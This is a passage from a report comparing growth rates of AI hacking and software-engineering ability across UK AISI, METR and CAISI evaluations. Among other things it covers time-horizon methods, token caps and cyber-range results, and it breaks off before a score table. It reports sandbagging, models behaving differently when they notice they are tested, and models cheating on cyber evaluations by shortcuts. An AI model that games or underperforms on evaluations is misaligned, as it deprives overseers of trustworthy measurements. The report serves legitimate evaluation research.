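UK AISI acknowledges that success in a controlled test may not carry over to real use, where speed, cost and the difficulty of fitting a model into existing systems also matter. The results cover one point in time, so they may leave out very recent models, and developers can change a model after its release. The government's press release adds that the findings are neither a prediction nor an assessment of current real-world risks.

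AISI's scores may also be too low because it gave the models less computing power than they could have used. It warns readers against making much of small differences. Its error bars cover only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, not the effects of a weak scaffold, a tight token cap or a wrong estimate of how long a task takes a human.

Another possible source of error is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. AISI had found that models can do this when told to. To see whether they also did it unprompted, AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts from past tests. The monitor found no case of a model reasoning about doing badly on purpose, although a few models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. AISI cautions that the monitor could miss a model that underperforms without writing about it. If a model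 sandbagged only on hacking tasks, its hacking score would fall behind its software score even if it was equally good at both.

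## The UK estimate of how fast cyber task length doubles, set against software

Unlike the success rates in the Trends Report, time horizons measure hacking and software engineering in the same unit, the time a skilled person would need to do a task. AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time for hacking time horizons and compares it with one for software engineering.

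### How to calculate a time horizon

METR developed the method for software tasks, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. AISI applies it to its narrow cyber suite.

METR first assigns each task a human time. It pays skilled people to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. One very slow attempt affects this mean less than it would affect an ordinary average. If two people succeed in 20 and 45 minutes, the human time is √(20 × 45), or 30 minutes. Where there are no usable timings, an expert estimates the time.

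Next, the model attempts every task several times, and the evaluators fit a curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

t is the time a human takes to do the task. The evaluators choose h and β separately for each model to fit the curve as closely as possible to its actual results. When t equals h, the log-odds are 0 and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

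An invented model with an h of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 would have these predicted success rates:

| Human time | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. The log-odds of 80% are ln 4, or 1.39, so

80% horizon = h / 2^(1.39/β)

The invented model's 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That ratio is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

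A horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean the model has an even chance at every task of that length. GPT-5's horizon is about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

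The last step is to find the trend. The evaluators take the models that were the best available when they came out and fit a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × (release date in months)

The doubling time is 1/b. Suppose the best model in January has a horizon of 12 minutes and the best model in November has a horizon of 48 minutes. The horizon has doubled twice in ten months, so the doubling time is five months. A doubling time of D months means horizons grow by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year.

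Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons used to calculate them. If every estimate of how long a task takes a person were twice too long, every horizon would double, but the slope of the trend, and so the doubling time, would stay the same. An unusually easy set of tasks has a similar effect, because it raises all the models' horizons together. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of their trend than in any one model's horizon.

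### AISI's estimates for hacking

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the 50% horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. The estimate appeared in the Trends Report, where AISI reported that the horizon had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called the 8-month figure an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter.

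In February 2026, AISI estimated internally that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about 5.9-fold per year, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI published the estimate in May and described it as an acceleration from the November figure of 8 months at both 50% and 80%.

The two estimates cover different periods, however. The 8-month estimate is slower because it starts in early 2023 and averages slower early progress with faster later progress. The 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, so it covers only the faster period. Hacking progress probably sped up in late 2024, but the drop from 8 to 4.7 months doesn't mean that it sped up between November and February.

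Other measures of AI progress sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports a clear acceleration in several of them, seemingly linked to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Easily checked tasks suit reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Capture the flag tasks and bug fixes with automatic tests are both easy to check, so the same change in training could have sped up hacking and software engineering together, without either skill driving the other.

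AISI had few models to fit its line to, so it tested how much any one of them affected the result. Leaving out a single model moved the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Task length would grow 7.6-fold a year at the faster rate and 5.3-fold at the slower one. This range is narrower than a full margin of error because it leaves out the uncertainty in the tasks and the human times.

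### Two models at the limit of the test

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out after the February estimate, and their results were well above both the 8-month and 4.7-month trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and the May post gives no doubling time that includes them.

One difficulty is that the test was almost too easy for the two models. AISI's longest narrow task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap.

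When a model rarely fails at any length, its 80% horizon lies beyond the longest task and depends on how steeply its success rate would fall on longer tasks. For example, a hypothetical model might succeed on 98% of 12-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 217 hours if its log-odds of success fell by 0.6 with each doubling in task length, but about 51 hours if they fell by 1.2. Results from six tasks that the model nearly always solves can't establish which rate is right. AISI recalculated each model's horizon 1,000 times from random redraws of the tasks and attempts, and the upper end of the resulting range was very high for these two models.

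METR's software tasks have the same problem, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% software horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, calls its task set nearly saturated and reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

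The two models are also ahead of trend on evidence that doesn't depend on long tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen public cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The jump AISI saw was therefore probably real, at least for Mythos Preview, though its size in hours is unknown.

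### The effect of the token cap

UK AISI keeps its cap of 2.5 million tokens because, without it, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The cap and a simple scaffold lower success rates enough to make the models comparable, but they also shorten every horizon. On its cyber ranges, AISI found that models kept making progress as the budget rose to 100 million tokens.

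Recent models gain most from larger budgets, so a fixed cap probably slows the measured growth too. Without a cap, and with tasks long enough to measure the result, the doubling time for hacking would probably be shorter than 4.7 months.

A token cap also favors models that use fewer tokens. AISI's study of token use suggests that tasks of eight to 12 hours should need far more than 2.5 million tokens, yet Mythos Preview finished them within the cap. Part of its lead over the trend may therefore come from efficiency, and an older model with a much higher cap might have solved some of the same tasks.

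METR also limits tokens, but before publishing a horizon it checks whether the model's budget was large enough. Its software horizons therefore better reflect what a model can do with plenty of tokens than AISI's cyber horizons, which reflect performance under a tight token limit.

### Errors in the human times

AISI timed human experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. METR has timed a larger share of its tasks overall. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR used expert estimates instead of timings for 29% of its 228 tasks. But METR also has few timings for long tasks, covering only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

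These errors may matter less for doubling times than for horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with several treatments of the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons were far less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

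Errors that vary with task length are more serious. For example, Kwa and colleagues at METR applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, using the benchmark's own time estimates, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The benchmark's annotators had underestimated how long METR's contractors would need, mostly on the easiest tasks. This makes weak models' horizons too short, so growth from weak to strong models looks too fast.

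AISI relies on estimates for most of its tasks, so a similar error could make its doubling time for hacking too short. If its experts instead underestimated the hardest tasks, the doubling time would be too long. More timings of both short and long tasks would help show whether either error occurred.

Even if tasks are timed perfectly, one doubling may be harder to achieve than another. Using results for 26 AI systems on METR's tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

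This could matter for AISI's series, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had an 80% cyber horizon of 16 minutes. If hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, some of the growth since late 2024 was easier to achieve than the doubling time suggests. METR's 80% software horizons were passing through the same range at about that time, so the flat stretch might have made progress in both skills look greater than it was.

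### The comparison with software

For software, AISI used METR's published results to calculate how quickly the 80% time horizon had been doubling since OpenAI's o1-preview. The doubling time was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. The 4.2-month figure is the fair comparison for the cyber estimate of 4.7 months, since neither includes Mythos Preview.

At these rates, horizons grow 5.9-fold a year for hacking and 7.2-fold for software. Over the 16 months from October 2024 to February 2026, they would have grown about 10.6-fold for hacking and 14-fold for software, which is about a third more. The difference is too small to mean much, because the software doubling time of 4.2 months falls within the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months that AISI found for hacking when it left out one model at a time.

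Two of METR's estimates of the software doubling time differ by about twice the gap between hacking and software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (5.4 months) to 131 days (4.3 months) when METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and replaced some of its testing software. METR attributes most of the changes in its horizons to the new mix of tasks and to chance.

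These are the main estimates from AISI and METR, with the yearly growth that each implies:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, November 2025 (AISI) | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Hacking since late 2024, 80% horizon (AISI) | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Software since late 2024, 80% horizon, without Mythos Preview (AISI, from METR's results) | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
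| The same with Mythos Preview | 4.0 months | 8-fold |
| Software since 2019, 50% horizon (Kwa and colleagues) | 6.8 months | 3.4-fold |
| Software since 2023, 50% horizon (METR) | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| Software since 2024, 50% horizon (METR) | 2.9 months | 17-fold |

Software skill appears to be growing much faster than hacking skill if we use the table's software doubling time of 2.9 months, but at about the same rate if we use 4.2 months. Both figures come from METR's results for broadly the same period. They may differ because they use different success thresholds, starting dates and models. METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026, after publishing the 2.9-month figure.

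### How independent the two series are

AISI used METR's results for software, so its comparison reflects differences in both the skills tested and the two organisations' testing methods. The comparison would have been cleaner if AISI had measured a software horizon on its own software tasks, with the same scaffold and token cap as its hacking tests.

According to METR, its tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so its horizons would rise somewhat even if models became much better only at hacking. This overlap makes the two growth rates look more alike than they would if METR had left out its cybersecurity tasks. The size of the effect depends on the share of cybersecurity tasks, and AISI's comparison doesn't adjust for the overlap.

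AISI borrowed the time-horizon method from METR, and METR now runs its tests on Inspect, an open-source program that AISI developed. This removes some accidental differences between the two series, but if the method has a flaw, such as treating every doubling as equally hard, it will affect both.

The sets of models also differ slightly. When METR updated its list in May 2026, it had measured Mythos Preview but not GPT-5.5. METR labels its Mythos Preview result "early". AISI's latest results come from a newer version of Mythos Preview that was better at hacking than the one it first tested.

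Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index, but adding it to METR's results shortened the software doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. If AISI fitted its line to about ten earlier models, evenly spaced in time, a change of that size would put Mythos Preview one to three months ahead of the software trend. The difference is modest evidence that its hacking improved more than its software engineering, though METR may have tested a weaker version.

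### Similar growth at different levels

Two horizons can double at the same rate and still differ greatly in length. If a model can do one-hour hacking tasks and four-hour software tasks, and both horizons double every five months, the software horizon will stay four times as long. The hacking horizon will reach any given length ten months after the software horizon does.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon was roughly 1.3 to 2.6 times as long for software as for cyber, if METR's usual ratio of four to six between 50% and 80% horizons holds for hacking. With that ratio, the model's 80% cyber horizon of 16 minutes would correspond to a 50% horizon of 64 to 96 minutes. METR measured the model's 50% software horizon at 122 minutes with its old testing software and 164 minutes with Inspect. The confidence interval for the 122-minute figure runs from about one hour to four, so the gap could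 be due to chance.

The horizon's level also depends on who is timed. On a handful of real issues from METR's code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The same model would therefore have a much shorter horizon if measured against the staff than against the contractors. If AISI's cyber experts work faster than METR's contractors, a model that is equally good at hacking and software engineering will appear worse at hacking.

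### Cyber horizons from outside government

A separate study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), shows how large this effect can be. It applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months. The best models had a 50% horizon of only six minutes in mid-2025, when METR put the software horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

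Much of that gap may come from the human completion times. Peters used the times in Cybench as the main guide for estimating other tasks, and agreed with a reader that this could help explain the low horizons. Cybench uses the time of the fastest team in a competition, which is a much tougher standard than a paid contractor's typical time. Peters called the work a rough research note, and *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) lists using a single attempt per task among its limits.

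In 2026, Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, published a larger study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The rate since 2024 is equivalent to about 4.3-fold growth a year, a little slower than AISI's estimate. The newest models in the study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, were already above both trend lines, according to *Import AI 452*. This suggests that AI hacking ability was improving faster than its earlier pace even before Mythos Preview.

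The three studies differ on whether AI is improving faster at hacking or at software engineering, though all found that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has been doubling within months. Peters found a doubling time of five months for hacking, when METR's figure for software was about seven. Lyptus found slower growth in hacking than METR found in software, both since 2019 (doubling every 9.8 months against 6.8) and since 2024 (5.7 against 2.9). AISI's estimates fall in between, with hacking growing slightly more slowly than software.

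Lyptus also measured Opus 4.6, which METR tested on software. With a budget of two million tokens, its 50% cyber horizon was about three hours, a quarter of the 12 hours METR found for software. The lower end of METR's confidence interval is 5.3 hours, so chance in METR's results probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The token budget may explain most of the fourfold gap between hacking and software horizons. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens on the tasks it had failed, its cyber horizon more than tripled, from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress. Some of the increase could be luck, because retrying only the failed tasks can raise a score but never lower it.

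## The UK institute's 2026 results on expert tasks and simulated networks

By spring 2026, the best models could solve nearly all of AISI's longest narrow cyber tasks, so time horizons no longer distinguished the leading models. AISI's reports on individual models from April to December 2026 give two other measures, success rates on expert-level tasks and results on cyber ranges. Unlike the Trends Report, these reports name the models, so outsiders can check whether the models that do best on cyber tasks also do best on software engineering.

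### Success rates on expert-level tasks

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI gave each recent model five attempts per task, with a limit per attempt of 50 million tokens for practitioner and expert tasks and 2.5 million for the two easier levels.

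The higher cap makes it risky to compare the 73% with scores from smaller budgets. The AI Security Institute found that around 8% of its narrow tasks were solved only when models had 10 million tokens or more. It also found that cyber time horizons for models released over the past year grew about 60% more steeply at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

AISI's longest tasks are not necessarily its hardest. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens, but failed more than a quarter of its attempts on expert-level tasks with 50 million. AISI may have used different versions of the model for the two results. Even so, the expert-level tasks were probably still hard enough to show differences between models when the longest tasks no longer were.

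AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a few weeks later. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives GPT-5.5's success rate on expert tasks as 71.4%, and press reports of the same evaluation give rates for three other models. Each of the four rates matches a whole number of successes in 105 attempts, so AISI probably used 21 expert tasks with five attempts each. With the same invented standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4/√21, or about nine percentage points.

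| Model | Success rate, expert level | Successes, if out of 105 | One standard error either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 | 63–80% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 72 | 60–77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 | 44–61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 | 40–57% |

GPT-5.5 had only three more successful attempts than Mythos Preview, too few to rank one above the other. The 16-point gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 is more convincing. It is nearly twice the standard error, and if the models all faced the same tasks, an unusually hard selection would have lowered every score, not just GPT-5.4's.

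Mythos Preview's success rate in the table is lower than the 73% AISI reported in April. On 105 attempts, the difference would be five successes. AISI may have rerun the model or changed some of the tasks, and either could easily produce a difference of that size.

Cheating may also have affected the scores. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An automatic check of the flag doesn't show whether a model exploited the intended flaw or found the answer through a shortcut. Unless evaluators read the transcripts and remove such cases, the success rate will overstate hacking skill.

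### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates an attack on a small company network of about 20 machines in four sub-networks. A model must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. An earlier paper from the institute, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has seven steps.

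Both ranges are easier targets than a well-run company. Models start with access to the network, no defenders respond, and setting off an alert carries no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

The earlier paper covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. No model finished. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which would take a human about six of the estimated 14 hours, so more than half of the work remained.

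AISI's posts of April and May 2026 give these results, with up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones:

| Range | Model | Runs completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
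| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version tested | none | – |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | – |

The newer version of Mythos Preview was a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved later in its development. Its rise from three completed runs of The Last Ones to six isn't strong evidence by itself that it was better, because two equally good versions would differ by at least three runs about a quarter of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that hacking ability can jump without the release of a new model.

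Cooling Tower has far fewer steps than The Last Ones but was harder to finish, so the number of steps is a poor guide to how difficult one range is relative to another. The most recent models in the earlier paper completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of Cooling Tower's seven steps, and none got beyond the third. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so AISI could not tell how well it would have handled the industrial equipment.

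### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company with sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted by AISI for models to find, and its security controls were stronger.

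AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

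A perfect record over so few runs doesn't prove that a model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would complete 12 runs out of 12 about one time in twenty. Still, the gap between these two models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance, unless Sol had only one or two attempts. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

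The test conditions limit what the result means for real networks. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the scores measure the models' skill rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Automated protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other caveats from AISI's technical report. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. One of the standard Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent security updates.

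AISI also set up the network incorrectly, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, though they still had no login details. The error makes the result weaker evidence that the models can break in from outside. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error can't explain why it failed where the newer models succeeded. In the next version, AISI plans to test outside and inside starting points separately.

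AISI had spent five months on the range and expected it to last much longer. Both newer models succeeded every time, so their success rates no longer show which is better, though time and cost still do. Constantin reports a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per successful run for GPT-6 Astra, against 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The widely reported run of 5 hours and 18 minutes, which cost about $50, was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest.

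All three models came from OpenAI, so the results don't yet show whether another company's model that is strong at programming would do as well on the Zero Energy range. AISI expects to test other developers' models on it later.

### Why results on a range can jump

A model completes a range only if it gets through every stage. If a range has n steps, and a model has the same independent chance p of passing each one, then

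chance of completing the range = pⁿ

On a 32-step range, small improvements at each step add up to a large change in the result. The averages below assume that a run ends at the first failed step.

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

If a model's success rate per step rises from 95% to 98%, its chance of completing the range rises from 19% to 52%. At lower success rates, a model can go from very weak to fairly good while its completion rate stays close to zero. The results on The Last Ones were similar, with the average number of steps completed rising for a year and a half before any model finished.

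The formula doesn't fit those results exactly, because the steps are not equally hard. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies a completion rate of about 21%, but it finished none of its ten runs. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which implies about 46%, but it finished three of ten. Both fell short probably because the later steps were harder. A single very hard step can also cause a sudden jump in completion rates, since every model that can't pass it scores zero.

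Retries make the jump even sharper. If a model has a 70% chance of passing a step on each try, two tries per step let it pass 91% of steps and complete a 32-step range about 5% of the time. A third try raises those figures to 97.3% and about 42%. A larger token budget allows more retries, which may be one reason no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Other tests show a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, though a more gradual one than Zero Energy shows. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, one of the company's test suites, rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, which use real software and hardware, the rate rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge at the top level, Elite.

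Chained steps probably don't explain the whole contrast on Zero Energy. If completing the range were like succeeding at three CyScenarioBench scenarios in a row, Sol's chance would be about 2% and Astra's about 21%. That would explain why Sol failed, but not why Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts. Persistence may explain some of the rest, since Astra's median successful run lasted almost two days. A new ability may also have mattered. AISI reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

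Software benchmarks usually average results over many separate tasks, so their scores tend to rise more smoothly than completion rates on a cyber range. If a model suddenly completes a range while its software score rises only a little, it has not necessarily improved more at hacking than at software engineering. The average number of steps completed is a fairer comparison, though it also depends on how hard each step is.

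### Whether hacking skill is a by-product of general progress

AISI suggested in its report on GPT-5.5 that hacking skill is a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. The Decoder adds that developers are not explicitly training the models to hack, while Digital Watch presents AISI's suggestion only as a possibility. Digital Watch's reading is safer, because AISI's tests measure a model's abilities and don't show how it acquired them.

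The main support for the idea that the cyber gains came from better general coding and reasoning is that models from Anthropic and OpenAI reached about the same level within weeks of each other. Both companies were improving those skills, whereas a training method known only to Anthropic would not have helped OpenAI. But both could also have trained their models on security tasks, and the cyber scores would look the same either way.

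When a model stalls partway through a range, UK AISI can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to plan and keep working over a long task. A model that became better at long tasks in general could therefore get further on a range without learning anything new about security.

The most direct test would compare software and hacking scores for the same models, but AISI did not publish matching software scores with its 2026 cyber results. The titles on AISI's blog between January and 26 October 2026 also include no separate report on software engineering trends. For its comparison in May, AISI used METR's software results and described software engineering as related to cyber but broader. In one case, two models rank in the same order on both kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.6 was well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on METR's software tasks and also got further on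 The Last Ones.

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI provide a partial test. For each benchmark, they estimated a coefficient for how much more likely newer models were to solve a task in at least two attempts. A larger coefficient means that more tasks became solvable with newer models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Coefficient for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 0.63 |
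| AISI's capture the flag tasks | Hacking | 0.49 |
| TerminalBench | Software work on the command line | 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 0.04 |

Newer models gained on all four benchmarks, as one would expect if general progress drove the improvement. However, they gained about twice as much on hacking as on TerminalBench and hardly at all on SWE-Bench Pro. Predicting hacking skill from SWE-Bench Pro would therefore have badly underestimated its growth. The large gain in mathematics suggests that reasoning may have mattered more than coding, although the researchers used only 12 FrontierMath tasks.

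The comparison is uneven because the hacking results cover ten models, including Mythos Preview, while the other results cover six and stop at GPT-5.4. Including Mythos Preview, which is strong at hacking, probably raised the hacking coefficient. The gap between the two skills was smaller for reliability, which is how often a model solves the tasks within its reach. The reliability coefficients were 0.22 for hacking, 0.15 for TerminalBench and 0.10 for SWE-Bench Pro.

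Progress is also less uniform than it would be if hacking skill were simply a by-product of coding skill. The AI Security Institute found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Some of these reversals would happen by chance, since each model makes only a few attempts per task. If many of them are real, a model can improve overall while losing particular skills, and a higher coding score would not guarantee better hacking.

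Comparing the two versions of Mythos Preview would test the by-product explanation better than any comparison between companies, because they are checkpoints of the same model and the newer one did better on both ranges. If AISI ran both on the same software tasks and found a similar improvement, that would support the explanation. If software scores stayed flat, the extra hacking skill would more likely have come from something specific to security.

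## The US institute's 2025 scores for seven models

In 2025, CAISI published both hacking and software engineering scores for each of seven models, in two evaluations meant to compare Chinese models with American ones. Unlike in the doubling-time comparison, one institute ran all the tests.

### The DeepSeek and Kimi evaluations

The US government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss. It used 19 benchmarks, including 13 that measured performance and others that covered areas such as security and censorship.

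In December, CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The table compares Kimi with all the earlier models except GPT-5-mini. CAISI seems to have reused its September scores for those models, since they match the figures that *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) took from the first evaluation.

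### The four benchmarks

Two of the benchmarks test hacking. Cybench is the set of 40 competition puzzles that CAISI had already used in the 2024 joint tests. CVE-Bench uses real flaws from the CVE list, a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The model has to exploit a flaw to cause a specified effect on a test server, and a program checks whether the effect occurred.

The public version of CVE-Bench has 40 critical flaws in open-source web applications, according to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. CAISI uses a non-public version that combines some of the public tasks with private ones. This version had only 15 tasks in the test logs that CAISI reviewed in November 2025.

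The software tests were SWE-bench Verified and Breakpoint, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI's logs cover 498 of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, which come from 12 public projects such as the web framework Django. According to Epoch AI, a human engineer would need less than an hour to fix most of these bugs, so they are shorter tasks than those in the longest band of AISI's Trends Report. SWE-bench Verified has since become much less useful as a measure, but in 2025 it still separated these models well.

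Breakpoint starts from working code. The evaluators damage one or more functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) in an existing project, and the model has to repair them so that the project's tests pass again. *Breakpoint* (2025) describes a project as a set of functions F, a set of tests T and a graph G that records which functions call which. To create a task, the evaluators replace a function f with a damaged version f′ and leave T and G alone:

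damaged project = (F with f replaced by f′, T, G)

In an online shop's program, for example, the damaged function might round prices wrongly, but the error would appear only in the invoices, which a different function prints. The model would have to trace the error back through the function calls. Evaluators can make such tasks from any project that has good tests, without waiting for someone to report a bug. The drawback is that the undamaged code may still be online or in a model's training data.

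The December table leaves out Breakpoint, so SWE-bench Verified has to stand for software engineering in the correlations below.

### Weighted tokens and the scaffold

CAISI sets its budgets in weighted tokens, which it defined in the DeepSeek report. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the weights:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is much larger than unique input because an agent usually rereads the whole conversation at every step. Suppose a model writes 50,000 tokens and reads 200,000 tokens of new text, but rereading brings its total input to 5 million. Its weighted total is 50,000 + 46,000 + 100,000 = 196,000 tokens. The weights roughly follow developers' prices, which are highest for writing, lower for reading new text and lowest for rereading.

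In 2026, CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens for each SWE-bench Verified task and used the simple ReAct scaffold from Inspect, AISI's testing software. Its 2025 settings may have been different. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compares models on Cybench at fixed levels of cost, because the usual tests measure peak ability under generous budgets.

CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions to the model, its scaffold and its token budget. For the DeepSeek evaluation, Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* also attributes developers' higher scores to differences in tools, random variation and changes to the dataset. If CAISI's settings lowered every model's score by the same amount, such as ten points, the correlations would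 not change, but they could if the settings lowered some models' scores more than others'.

### The scores

These are CAISI's scores, in percent of tasks solved:

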